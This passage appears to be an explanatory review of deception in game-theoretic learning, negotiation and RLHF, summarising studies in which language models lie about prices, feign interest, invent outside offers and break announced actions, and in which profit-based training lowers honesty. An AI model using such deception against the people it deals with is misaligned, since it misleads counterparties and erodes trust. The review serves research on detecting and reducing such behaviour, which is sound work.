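A weak copy benefits both firms. In the example, the victim earns more than 32 as long as δ is below about 0.47. When the victim raises its price, the deceiver profits by raising its own price too, which brings some customers back to the victim. An honest learner ignores this response and charges too little. The victim's profit peaks at δ = 0.25, where it charges the price it would have chosen if it had known how its rival would respond.

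Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception and find it in their example of two firms. Buyers purchase 100 units in total whatever the prices, and they prefer the victim's product unless it is much more expensive. Each unit costs 30 to make. With honest learning, the victim earns about 889 and the other firm 222. If the other firm deceives the victim and targets any profit between 222 and 889, both earn more than they do with honest learning. In the main simulation, the deceiver reaches its target of 1,000, while the victim's profit falls to about 828.

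Tang and colleagues conclude that a greedy deceiver in this market can attain any profit, however high. But at a copying strength of 1, the deceiver earns 2,000 and already makes all 100 sales. It could earn more only if the victim's sales were negative. The assumption that buyers never give up on the product also means that both firms could always earn more by raising their prices by the same amount, so this market has no Pareto optimum for them.

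### When both firms copy

If both firms in the first example copy each other at full strength, both prices rise to 6. Each firm's tests now show the effect of raising both prices together, which a cartel would want to know. Each firm earns 36, and the outcome is Pareto optimal for the two firms, though again at the buyers' expense.

Mutual deception can also lead to a Pareto optimum that favours one side. In this market, the outcome is Pareto optimal if the two copying strengths multiply to 1 and aren't too unequal. For example, if one firm copies at a strength of 1.25 and the other at 0.8, the first earns 39.9 and the second 31.3.

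But the firms have no reason to stop there, because each would gain by copying more strongly if the other's strength stayed the same. If both increase their strength to 1.5, prices rise to 8 and each firm earns 32 again. At a strength of 2, both charge 12 and sell nothing.

The firms don't face this danger in Tang and colleagues' market, where buyers always purchase 100 units. When the two firms deceive each other in a simulation, they reach their target profits of 1,200 and 1,800, compared with 889 and 222 when both are honest.

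### Stability and immunity

Tang and colleagues prove that the agents settle close to the deceptive equilibrium under several conditions. Honest learning must reliably lead to a single equilibrium. There must be a copying strength at which the deceiver reaches its target at a stable outcome, and small departures from that strength must die out. The tests must be small and fast, the deceiver must adjust the copying strength slowly by comparison, and the agents must start near that outcome.

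If the deceiver's target is too ambitious, no strength may meet these conditions. In one two-player example, the deceiver's cost is 0.5 when it is honest, and deception can lower it to −4.83 at a strength of 5/9. A stronger copy would raise the cost again. If the deceiver sets a target below −4.83, it will keep changing its strength without reaching the target, and the learning process can become unstable. Even when a higher target is attainable, as in the market with 100 units, the agents may have to start closer to the deceptive equilibrium to reach it.

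Some games are immune to this deception. Suppose the victim chooses x, the deceiver chooses y, and the victim's cost depends only on 3x + y. The victim can bring this sum to its best value whatever the deceiver does. At that point, small changes in y don't affect the victim's cost, so the deceiver can't mislead the victim by copying its tests.

This protection is fragile. If we subtract y from the victim's cost, its best choice of x and the honest equilibrium stay the same. But the deceiver's movements now affect the victim's cost even when the victim has chosen its best x, so the deception works again. Competing firms don't have this protection, because a rival's price normally affects a firm's sales. Tang and colleagues find that no choice of parameters would protect the firms in their market.

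### More than two firms

*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of firms. In its model, the victim loses more customers by raising its price if the alternatives are more desirable. A deceiver that copies at strength δ makes the victim act as if the deceiver's product had only 1 − δ times its true desirability. At full strength, the victim sets its price as if raising it would send no customers to the deceiver. A firm with a more desirable product can therefore mislead its rivals more.

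The firms may learn at different speeds and use tests of different sizes, but the deceiver then needs to know the size of the victim's tests as well as their frequency. Tang and colleagues prove that learning remains stable if a single deceiver's copying strength is below 1. If the strength is below 2, any equilibrium that exists is a true Nash equilibrium of the market as the victim misperceives it. With several deceivers, the same limits apply to the square root of the sum of their squared strengths.

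In a simulation with three firms, firm 1 deceives firm 3 and raises its own profit from about 951 to 1,200, using a deception strength of nearly 2.5. The simulation uses 2.18 for a number that describes how firm 3's profit responds to its own price, but the model's formula gives 1.93. With the correct number, firm 1 would earn about 1,071 if it were honest and would need a strength of only about 1.1 to reach 1,200. The deception would also raise firm 2's profit from about 1,261 to 1,444 and firm 3's from 602 to 616, so all three firms would gain, while buyers would pay more for the same number of units.

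### Random tests and leaked signals

A deceiver can predict a regular wave once it knows the frequency. Many learning programs explore at random instead, which should make them harder to copy. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies this case. A bandit learner sees only the payoff of the action it has just taken. In each round it moves a small step from its current action in a random direction, observes the result and adjusts. For a single price, the direction is up or down, as in the tests of 4.10 and 3.90.

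The deceiver receives a signal about the victim's random step and adds a multiple of that signal to its own action. The signal can be noisy, distorted or sometimes missing. The deception still works if the signal is correlated with the victim's step, because unrelated noise averages out. The bias in what the victim learns is

c × Γ × (effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost),

where c is the deceiver's chosen strength and Γ measures how much of the victim's step comes through in the average signal. If the deceiver misses half of the signals, Γ falls by half, but the deceiver can make up for this by doubling c.

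Tang and colleagues prove that the agents settle near a deceptive equilibrium if

γ − |c| × L × |Γ| > 0.

Here γ measures how strongly honest learning pulls the agents towards the equilibrium, and L measures how quickly the deceiver's effect on the victim changes with the agents' actions. In the first price example, γ is 3 and both L and Γ are 1 if the deceiver sees every test perfectly, so the condition holds for any strength below 3. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate as with honest learning, though a stronger copy can make learning less accurate.

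The paper also gives a test for whether deception pays. When each agent controls a single number, such as a price, the test multiplies three quantities at the honest equilibrium:

- the effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's payoff, times Γ;
- how far the victim's equilibrium action moves for each unit of bias;
- the effect of the victim's action on the deceiver's payoff.

If the product isn't zero, the deceiver can gain from a small amount of copying. If it is negative, the deceiver gains by moving against the victim's tests instead of with them. In the price example, the product is 4 × 4/15 × 4, or about 4.27, so a strength of 0.1 should raise the deceiver's profit by about 0.43. The actual increase is 0.44. This check assumes that the honest equilibrium isn't at the edge of the permitted actions, and it doesn't show how strong the best deception would be.

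If the first quantity is zero, the equilibrium doesn't move and the victim is immune. This can happen because the deceiver's action has no effect on the victim at the honest equilibrium, but the victim can't count on that. The victim has more control over the leak. The deceiver must react in the same round, before the victim sees its payoff, so a leak that arrives one round late is useless. The victim can also draw a new random step after the leak, or privately reverse the step half the time.

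Tang and colleagues simulated these defences with two players who place demand on two shared resources. The deceiver received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and copied it at a strength of 0.8. At the deceptive equilibrium, the victim's total demand falls from its honest-equilibrium level of 2.67 to 1.92, and the deceiver's rises from 3.67 to 4.02. This lowers the deceiver's cost by about 1.15 and raises the victim's by about 0.77. On average over 300 runs, each of the three defences brought the players back close to the honest equilibrium.

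### False messages between learners

Learners that share information can also be deceived by false messages. *Equilibrium analysis of distributed aggregative game with misinformation* (Yuan, Cheng and Ma, 2024) studies players whose costs depend on an average over the whole group. No player can observe this average, so each estimates it by exchanging messages with its neighbours in a network. The deceiver adds a false amount to its messages and corrects for it in its own estimate.

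The risk of raising suspicion limits this deceiver. Each player may be wrong about the others' costs, but expects them to act sensibly given what it believes those costs are. If their actions look too odd, it may doubt its picture of the game. Yuan and colleagues prove that learning settles at an outcome where every action taken looks within a certain tolerance of the best one, and their upper bound on this tolerance grows with the size of the lie. For games with quadratic costs, they also derive which lies benefit the deceiver and which is best for a given tolerance.

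All of these papers on deceptive learning rely on mathematical proofs and simulations. None reports a test in real markets or on deployed learning systems.

### Equilibria calculated from false rewards

Agents can also calculate an equilibrium before they act, from their beliefs about one another's rewards. In *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) prove several results about what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

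Small mistakes about rewards can leave players much worse off. In one game, the only equilibrium gives each player 10. If the players misjudge some of the rewards by 2, the game they believe they are playing has a different equilibrium, also its only one, which actually gives each of them −10.

Procaccia and Rosenschein call an equilibrium robust if it withstands all errors up to a given size. To withstand errors of up to ε, each player's action must beat every alternative by at least 2ε, since errors could make the chosen action look worse by ε and another look better by ε. If the two firms could charge only whole-number prices, their honest equilibrium would withstand errors of up to 1, because a price of 4 earns 32 and a price of 3 or 5 earns 30. When firms can change their prices by tiny amounts, no equilibrium is robust, because a slightly different price earns almost the same profit.

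A player can also cause such mistakes on purpose. The table shows the true rewards in one of Procaccia and Rosenschein's examples, with player 1's reward first.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses up | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Player 1 chooses down | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

If player 1 is honest, player 2 knows that "down" is always better for player 1 and chooses "left", so each gets 1. If player 1 instead falsely claims that "down" would always give it −1, player 2 expects it to choose "up" and so chooses "right". Player 1 then chooses "down" and gets 2, while player 2 gets 0. Both (1, 1) and (2, 0) are Pareto optimal, so the lie moves the players from one Pareto optimum to another that favours the deceiver.

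This deceiver avoids the waste caused by a lone firm that copies its rival's tests. Unlike that firm, however, it has to act against its own stated preferences, and player 2 may notice the contradiction afterwards.

False rewards can also help both players. In another example, honesty gives each player a reward of 1. Player 1 has an action that could give both of them 9, but if player 2 expected it, player 2 would respond with an action that gave itself 10 and player 1 nothing. By claiming to prefer a different action, player 1 gets player 2 to choose the action that lets both get 9.

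Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that in a two-player game, a computer can quickly determine whether a lie would give a player more than a chosen amount. With three or more players, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They suggest that manipulation may therefore matter less in larger groups, though they leave open how hard typical cases are. A firm that copies its rival's tests doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can adjust the strength of the copy until its own profit reaches the target.

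## Negotiators who feign interest: people and language models

The learning firms influenced each other without communicating, whereas negotiators talk. Usually no formula determines the deal from what they say, so a lie works only if the other side believes it and changes its offer. For example, a negotiator can pretend to want something and then give it up in exchange for a concession.

Suppose two business partners, A and B, must choose a site for their shop and divide 100 units of start-up money. Both prefer the town centre to the suburbs, and the centre is worth 40 units to each of them. If both are honest, they choose the centre and split the money equally, for a result of (90, 90). Now suppose A claims to see no advantage in the centre but offers to accept it for an extra 20 units. B agrees, and the result is (110, 70). This is still a Pareto optimum, because both get the site they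 prefer and any other division of the money would help one partner at the other's expense.

B may even think the deal is fair, because each partner would gain 70 if the centre really were worth nothing to A. But B would pay no more than 40, because at any higher price it would do better to accept the suburbs and split the money equally. A can therefore get at most 130, which leaves B with 50.

The tactic also has risks. If B actually preferred the suburbs, it would agree to them, and A would lose the site it wanted. If both partners pretend to prefer the suburbs, they may open the shop there and get 50 each, when honesty would have given them 90. A also has to keep its claim believable throughout a conversation, whereas the robots' decoy goals worked by changing how the robots shared their work.

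### Experiments with people

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this tactic in a simulated laboratory negotiation. They call an issue on which both sides want the same outcome a common-value issue, and point out that negotiators often fail to notice that they agree. Participants misrepresented their interest in such an issue in 28% of negotiations. Some claimed a preference they didn't have, while others concealed their real preference when the other side offered what they wanted.

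O'Connor and Carnevale found that feigning interest led to favourable results for the negotiators who did it. The negotiators' ambition predicted these results better than how accurately they understood the other side. Ambitious negotiators may also bargain harder in other ways, so the lie may not account for all of their success.

A negotiator can also feign interest in something that is worthless to them. In an example from *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016), a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to the man. The woman wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest and want equal gains, she takes two apples and he takes everything else, so each gets $20. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, she can "give up" the oranges in return for all three apples. This looks like an equal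 split, but she gets $30 and he gets $15. The outcome is Pareto optimal because he could gain only by taking an apple from her.

The woman has copied the man's preferences, as a deceiver can also do under Adjusted Winner. Gratch and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best lie when each side only ranks the issues and the issues are equally large and divisible. Suppose five issues are worth 1 to 5 points each and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. An honest deal gives each side 10.5 points. A copier can get 12.75 and leave the other side with 7.5. If the reported preferences were true, every division that allocates everything would be efficient, so the copier can propose one that looks equal and is also Pareto optimal for the true preferences.

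Gratch and colleagues call this the "fixed-pie lie" because it confirms people's common assumption that the two sides want exactly opposite things, as if they were dividing a pie of fixed size. The researchers asked 75 participants to read a dialogue about dividing fruit and imagine that they were one of the negotiators. The final offer was always the same. When the other negotiator had claimed to share the participant's preferences, 88% accepted the offer, compared with 58% when it had been honest and 56% when it had revealed nothing. When the other negotiator was honest, participants could see that it was keeping most of the benefit, so the offer looked greedy.

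Participants trusted the liar about as much as they trusted the honest negotiator. But the participants had nothing at stake and couldn't make a counteroffer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the liar would gain from lying in a real negotiation.

Lying too early can also backfire. If a negotiator claims to like apples best and then learns that the other side likes them least, it has to accept the apples or admit the lie. In simulations where the two sides had opposite rankings, the fixed-pie lie worked best once the deceiver knew the other side's full ranking, and honesty did better at some earlier stages.

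### Questions and reverse offers

The man can test the woman's claim by proposing the opposite trade, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all the fruit equally, she would be as happy with this as with her own proposal, but it would actually give her nothing she values. Gratch and colleagues suggest such reverse offers as a defence, because the liar must either refuse, which exposes the lie, or accept a worse deal.

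A direct question is a weaker test. If B asks A which site it prefers, A can no longer simply keep quiet, but it can still lie or avoid the question. In an example from Gratch and colleagues, a negotiator asked about apples and oranges replies that it prefers bananas to pears. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, distinguishes false statements and omissions from paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. For example, A could truthfully point out that rents are lower in the suburbs. B should therefore ask for a clear answer, then make an offer that A would lose by refusing or accepting if the answer were false.

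### Language models that divide items

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and co-authors trained agents to divide a set of items by negotiating in ordinary language. Some agents came to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could concede those items later.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1, in the same game and in three conversations that involved persuasion, such as a seller inviting a buyer to view a house. Although the models were not instructed to deceive, a judge model labelled their statements deceptive in about 26% of turns across the four tasks, and about 40% in the game.

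The researchers also measured how far each conversation moved the listener's beliefs from the truth, and this measure agreed best with human ratings of deception. The game with items had the lowest average score of the four tasks, so although the models made many false statements in it, they misled their partners less on average than in the other tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues report that most models played badly and answered literally, so some of the false statements may have been mistakes rather than tactics.

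The models misled their partners much more when the researchers told them to deceive, but less than they did by default when told only to do as well as possible for themselves. These results suggest that the models could deceive when told to in this game but didn't readily use deception to win. The models are now old, and newer ones might play better.

Feigning interest requires using knowledge of a partner's preferences to get a better deal, and even newer models may lack this skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their partners' preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They responded to what the partner wanted without asking for enough of what they valued most. In the shop example, such an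 agent would know that B wanted the centre but might not ask for anything in return.

The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the issues were worth to each side. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This made individual turns look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

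### Lies about price that don't pay

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models on a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game with up to six rounds of offers and messages. Each model played both the buyer and the seller, negotiating over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer always valued the good more than the seller did, so every deal was Pareto optimal and failing to agree was wasteful.

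In some negotiations, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own limit and a range for its partner's. In theory, the informed side should get most of the surplus, which is the difference between the two limits. The table shows how much it got and how a judge model rated the honesty of its statements about its own limit. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying.

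| Model | Surplus share of informed seller | Surplus share of informed buyer | Honesty, 0 to 4 (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09, 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04, 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20, 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13, 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25, 1.23 |

The informed agents misled their partners but still got less than half of the surplus. Their instructions gave them a role, a persona, the price limits and the rules, but didn't ask them to deceive. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that such claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's ambitious offers moved it in that side's favour.

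At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition, so the results were almost always efficient. But the study had no comparison group of informed agents that told the truth, so the lies may have had no effect, or they may have kept the informed side from getting an even worse price.

We also can't learn from these tests whether more honest models earn less. Every model averaged about half of the surplus, but this was inevitable because each model negotiated with itself, so any gain for its seller was a loss for its buyer.

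### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. When the buyer was the informed side and faced an untrained seller, training increased the buyer's share by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47% of the surplus and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72.

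With one method, the trained seller's average price was higher than the buyer's limit. A trade at such a price is still Pareto optimal, since a lower price would hurt the seller, but it leaves the buyer worse off than no deal. The bargaining solutions described earlier rule out such outcomes, but a language model that negotiates badly can accept them.

The researchers rewarded profit, not deception, so the fall in honesty was a by-product of training. It may not have been the main cause of the higher profits, because the messages remained bland while the offers became much more aggressive, and an agent can raise its price without lying more persuasively.

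When the same model learned both roles by negotiating with itself, the results favoured the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the seller's average gain rose by 15% of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 22%.

Training can also reduce deception. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model to mislead less in the conversations about viewing a house. It scored 0.11 for misleading the listener, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-following version. It was also less successful at the task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53.

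### Strategy or error

A false statement by a language model may be a bargaining tactic or a mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers some evidence of tactics from simulated supply chains. High-demand buyers had a reason to pretend that they needed less, because the supplier would otherwise demand more of the surplus. On average, they imitated low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers imitated them in 1.3%. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, and random mistakes would not explain it.

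These buyers didn't hide their type very well, though. When they made the first offer, those with high demand asked for about 78 units on average and those with low demand for about 42.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives reasons to suspect error rather than deception. One negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller included a false claim about cost, which the buyer later relied on. But Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost. A safeguard blocked such a trade, and both sides got nothing. An agent that can misjudge its own interests so badly may also misstate its costs without intending to deceive.

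An invented outside offer looks more deliberate, because it improves the speaker's bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models made up such offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. But language models also invent facts when they have nothing to gain, so a made-up offer doesn't prove that the model meant to gain from it.

### Lying and efficient deals

Frequent liars can still reach efficient agreements. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on negotiation cases from business school courses. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average. GPT-5 pairs achieved 96%, GPT-5.2 pairs 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75%.

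Gemini 3 Pro also did significantly better than the students in this case, although its lie rate was about 40% according to a judge model, compared with 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's models lied much less, at rates roughly from single digits to the low teens, and one of them, Grok 4, also reached significantly more efficient deals than the students. Efficient deals were therefore possible with both high and low lie rates. These averages don't show whether a particular lie moved a deal in the liar's favour.

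A larger share of the gains is also poor evidence of deception, since other tactics can produce it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between agents that followed instructions written by entrants. Agents whose instructions emphasised dominance claimed more value in the deals they made. The competition measured forceful bargaining rather than lying, but successful lying may lead to the same deal.

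### One greedy agent in a group

In larger groups, researchers have mostly told agents to be selfish or obstructive instead of testing whether they lie unprompted. Two replication studies used a game in which several parties negotiate over a project and each has private scores for the possible deals. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), telling agents to be greedy reduced the rate of five-party agreements from 70% to zero with GPT-4o mini and from 100% to 30% with Qwen 2.5 32B. The final deals also became less equal. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 with GPT-4o mini and from 0.12 to 0.19 with Qwen.

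A single greedy agent may do less damage. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), the party representing an environmental group scored higher with greedy instructions than with cooperative ones. With some models, the parties as a whole also reached large agreements more often, perhaps because the others conceded earlier. This resembles a deceiver's gain without a loss of efficiency, but the agent was told to be greedy, and a greedy agent can refuse to compromise without saying anything false.

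*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which five parties negotiate repeatedly, and one of them presents plausible preferences while secretly trying to prevent any agreement. Each of the 20 scenarios has eight to ten possible deals that would satisfy all the honest parties. The deceiver succeeds only if the parties fail to agree, so it has no reason to steer them to a Pareto optimum that favours it over the others.

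### Broken announcements in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said they would do with what they did. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. The researchers told the agents to maximise their payoffs but didn't tell them to lie. But the agents had to state their planned action and planned announcement separately, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

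In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive meal gives a diner 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all five order cheap meals, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If all order expensive ones, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. Whatever the others order, a diner gains 3.8 by switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one, because the diner pays only a fifth of the extra cost.

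| Group of five | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | Cheap | 2.99 |

The GPT agents lied to one another and ended up with the only combination of orders that isn't Pareto optimal. The Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but few afterwards, and reached the same result by announcing expensive meals and then ordering them. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Their private plans almost always described this in advance, though they had nothing obvious to gain from it.

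Shi and colleagues found that in the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, the agents had stated the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. This suggests that most of these agents weren't simply changing their minds. But the plans are also text that the models generated, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and the Llama agents show that a planned falsehood isn't always a sensible strategy.

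When one Claude agent that announced first dined with four Llama agents, it earned 5.99 per round, far more than it would have among other Claude agents. The Llama agents earned 1.95 each, about a third less than they would have among themselves. If one diner orders the expensive meal and the other four order the cheap one, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. This outcome is Pareto optimal, because any other combination of orders would leave that diner with less.

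Shi and colleagues explain such gaps by saying that Llama agents treat an announcement as a commitment and respond by cooperating, while GPT and Claude agents treat it as mere talk. But Llama agents also ordered cheap meals when they played only one another, although almost all of them had announced expensive ones. And when the Claude agent announced last, its deception rate fell from 55% to 15%, yet it still earned 5.54. Most of its gain therefore seems to have come from ordering the expensive meal while the other diners ordered cheap ones, whether or not it lied about its order. A version of the game without announcements would show how much the lies added.

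In another game, each of five agents decides whether to go to a bar. Those who go get 10 each if at most two go, but lose 5 each if more do. Staying at home gives 0. Llama agents broke 98.6% of their announcements in this game and earned almost exactly 0, so they must have kept announcing that they would go and then stayed at home. If each was trying to scare the others away, they succeeded, but none of them used the empty bar, where two could have earned 10 each without hurting anyone. A single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents did use it and earned 7.40 per round, while the Llama agents earned about as little as before.

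Experience sometimes made agents more honest, as reputation can in repeated sales, but honesty didn't always raise their payoffs. In a game about paying into a shared fund, everyone gets 7.5 if all contribute everything and 5 if nobody contributes. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and 8% in the last, and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. GPT agents' broken announcements also fell, from 97% to 5%, but their average payoff slipped from 5.12 to 5.03. By the end, they mostly announced that they would contribute almost nothing and did as they said.

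## People with different aims training one model

Language models can negotiate for people with different goals. People can also disagree about how a model they share should behave. They all want it to be capable, but each wants it to write the kind of answer they prefer.

Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, usually while limiting how far its behaviour moves from the original. The ratings are the raters' reports, and the training procedure is the agreement rule.

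### A rater who exaggerates

Suppose three departments of a company, A, B and C, share an assistant. A strongly dislikes long answers, B strongly dislikes technical terms, and C strongly dislikes warnings. Each mildly likes the other two features. A strong dislike has a weight of −3 and a mild liking a weight of +1. A department's payoff from a feature is its weight if the assistant uses the feature as much as possible, and the negative of that weight if the assistant avoids it.

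The developer estimates each department's weights from its ratings and averages them across departments. If all three departments are honest, every feature has an average weight of (−3 + 1 + 1)/3, or −1/3, so the model learns to avoid all three features. Each department gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

Now suppose A rates answers as if it gave technical terms and warnings a weight of +3 each. The average weight of each becomes (3 − 3 + 1)/3, or +1/3, so the model learns to write A's ideal answers.

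| Who exaggerates | The model's answers | True utilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Short, plain, no warnings | (1, 1, 1) |
| Only A | Short, technical, with warnings | (5, −3, −3) |
| Everyone | Long, technical, with warnings | (−1, −1, −1) |

A's lie leads to a Pareto optimum, because any other combination of features would be worse for A. A doesn't need to know what the others want, since overstating its weights can only move each feature in the direction A prefers. But B and C have the same reason to exaggerate, and if all three do, they get an assistant that they all like less than the one they would have got by reporting honestly.

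A can exaggerate even if it can only say which of two answers is better, because the reward model infers the strength of a preference from how consistent the choices are. Under the usual formula, if one answer is worth d more to a rater than another, the rater chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. To exaggerate, A only has to choose the more technical answer more consistently than it would if it were honest.

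A rater can also pretend to dislike something. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters who each care about a different feature. One answer scores 1/2 on both features, and another scores 3/4 on the first rater's feature and 0 on the second's. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins because it has the higher total, and each rater gets 1/2. If the first rater claims to dislike the other's feature, the second answer wins, which gives the first rater 3/4 and the other nothing. Both answers are Pareto optimal, but the raters' total utility falls from 1 to 3/4.

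Training the model to make the worst-off rater as happy as possible doesn't prevent this kind of lie. In a similar example, the deceiver claims to get nothing from the compromise, so the model learns to reject it in the deceiver's favour.

### How much damage one rater can do

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of k raters labels a fixed set of answer pairs. Each rater values an answer by its known features, using private weights. A strategic rater invents false weights and labels the answers accordingly. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average utility.

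Under one existing method, a single strategic rater can provably destroy almost all of the benefit to the group. In a simplified version of the example used in the proof, nine honest raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at nothing, while a tenth values X at nothing and Y at 0.01. Y also has an ornate layout, which nobody cares about. The tenth rater pretends to love ornate layouts, so that Y appears to be worth 10 to it. Y then wins by 10 to 9, and the raters' true total value falls from 9 to 0.01.

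This is still a Pareto optimum, because the tenth rater would lose a little if the model went back to X. The lie works only because the rater is allowed to claim a preference stronger than all the others' combined. If no rater could claim more than 1, X would win by 9 to 1.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data the developer collects.

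The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. A random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and uses their favourite, gives each rater about 0.1 on average, for a total of about 1. The compromise would give a total of 9.9, and all ten would prefer it. The theorem also allows strategyproof rules that choose only between two fixed answers, but these fail when the raters want something else.

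To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, as in the example with the three departments. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's choices, with a margin of error. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed choices most probable.)
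2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

The method would be strategyproof if the estimates were exact, because a median resists exaggeration and only its sign determines whether the model uses a feature. With a limited number of ratings, the developer might mistake a slight liking for a dislike, so a rater may still gain by overstating the liking. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour the model could learn, since a lie might lead the model to any part of that range.

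The median can give everyone a bad result even when everyone is honest. In the departments example, the median weight of every feature is +1, so the model writes long, technical answers with warnings, and each department gets −1. The result is the same when everyone exaggerates under the average, just as mutual lying about the warehouse led to the honest median.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average, which is true if the raters' weights are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. If a company had thousands of raters, a third with each department's weight, the median would still be +1 and the average −1/3.

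### Ratings pooled without names

Developers often pool all the raters' comparisons of answers without recording who made them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard RLHF then selects the same answer as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters who understand this rule may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

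For example, suppose three raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while two prefer Y to X and X to Z. X gets 8 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets none. If the two raters falsely place X below Z, X falls to 6 points and Y wins with 7. Y is Pareto optimal, because it is the two raters' true favourite. The lie can also go wrong. If there were three raters on each side and all six placed the other side's favourite last, X, Y and Z would tie at 6 points each, although everyone likes Z least.

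Kim and colleagues propose a method that limits what a group can gain. For each answer, they find the share of raters who prefer it to its strongest rival, then train the model to give each answer with a probability proportional to that share. A group can't raise its favourite's share by lying, because it already prefers that answer to every other, but it can lower the shares of other answers. A group that makes up 20% of the raters can't raise the probability of its favourite above 60%.

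They tested this with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and simulated the lies. A manipulating group raised the probability of its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF. The gain was 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in direct comparisons. It was 0.09 points with one setting of Kim and colleagues' method. However, the version that follows the shares most closely made less popular recommendations, which raters preferred to a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

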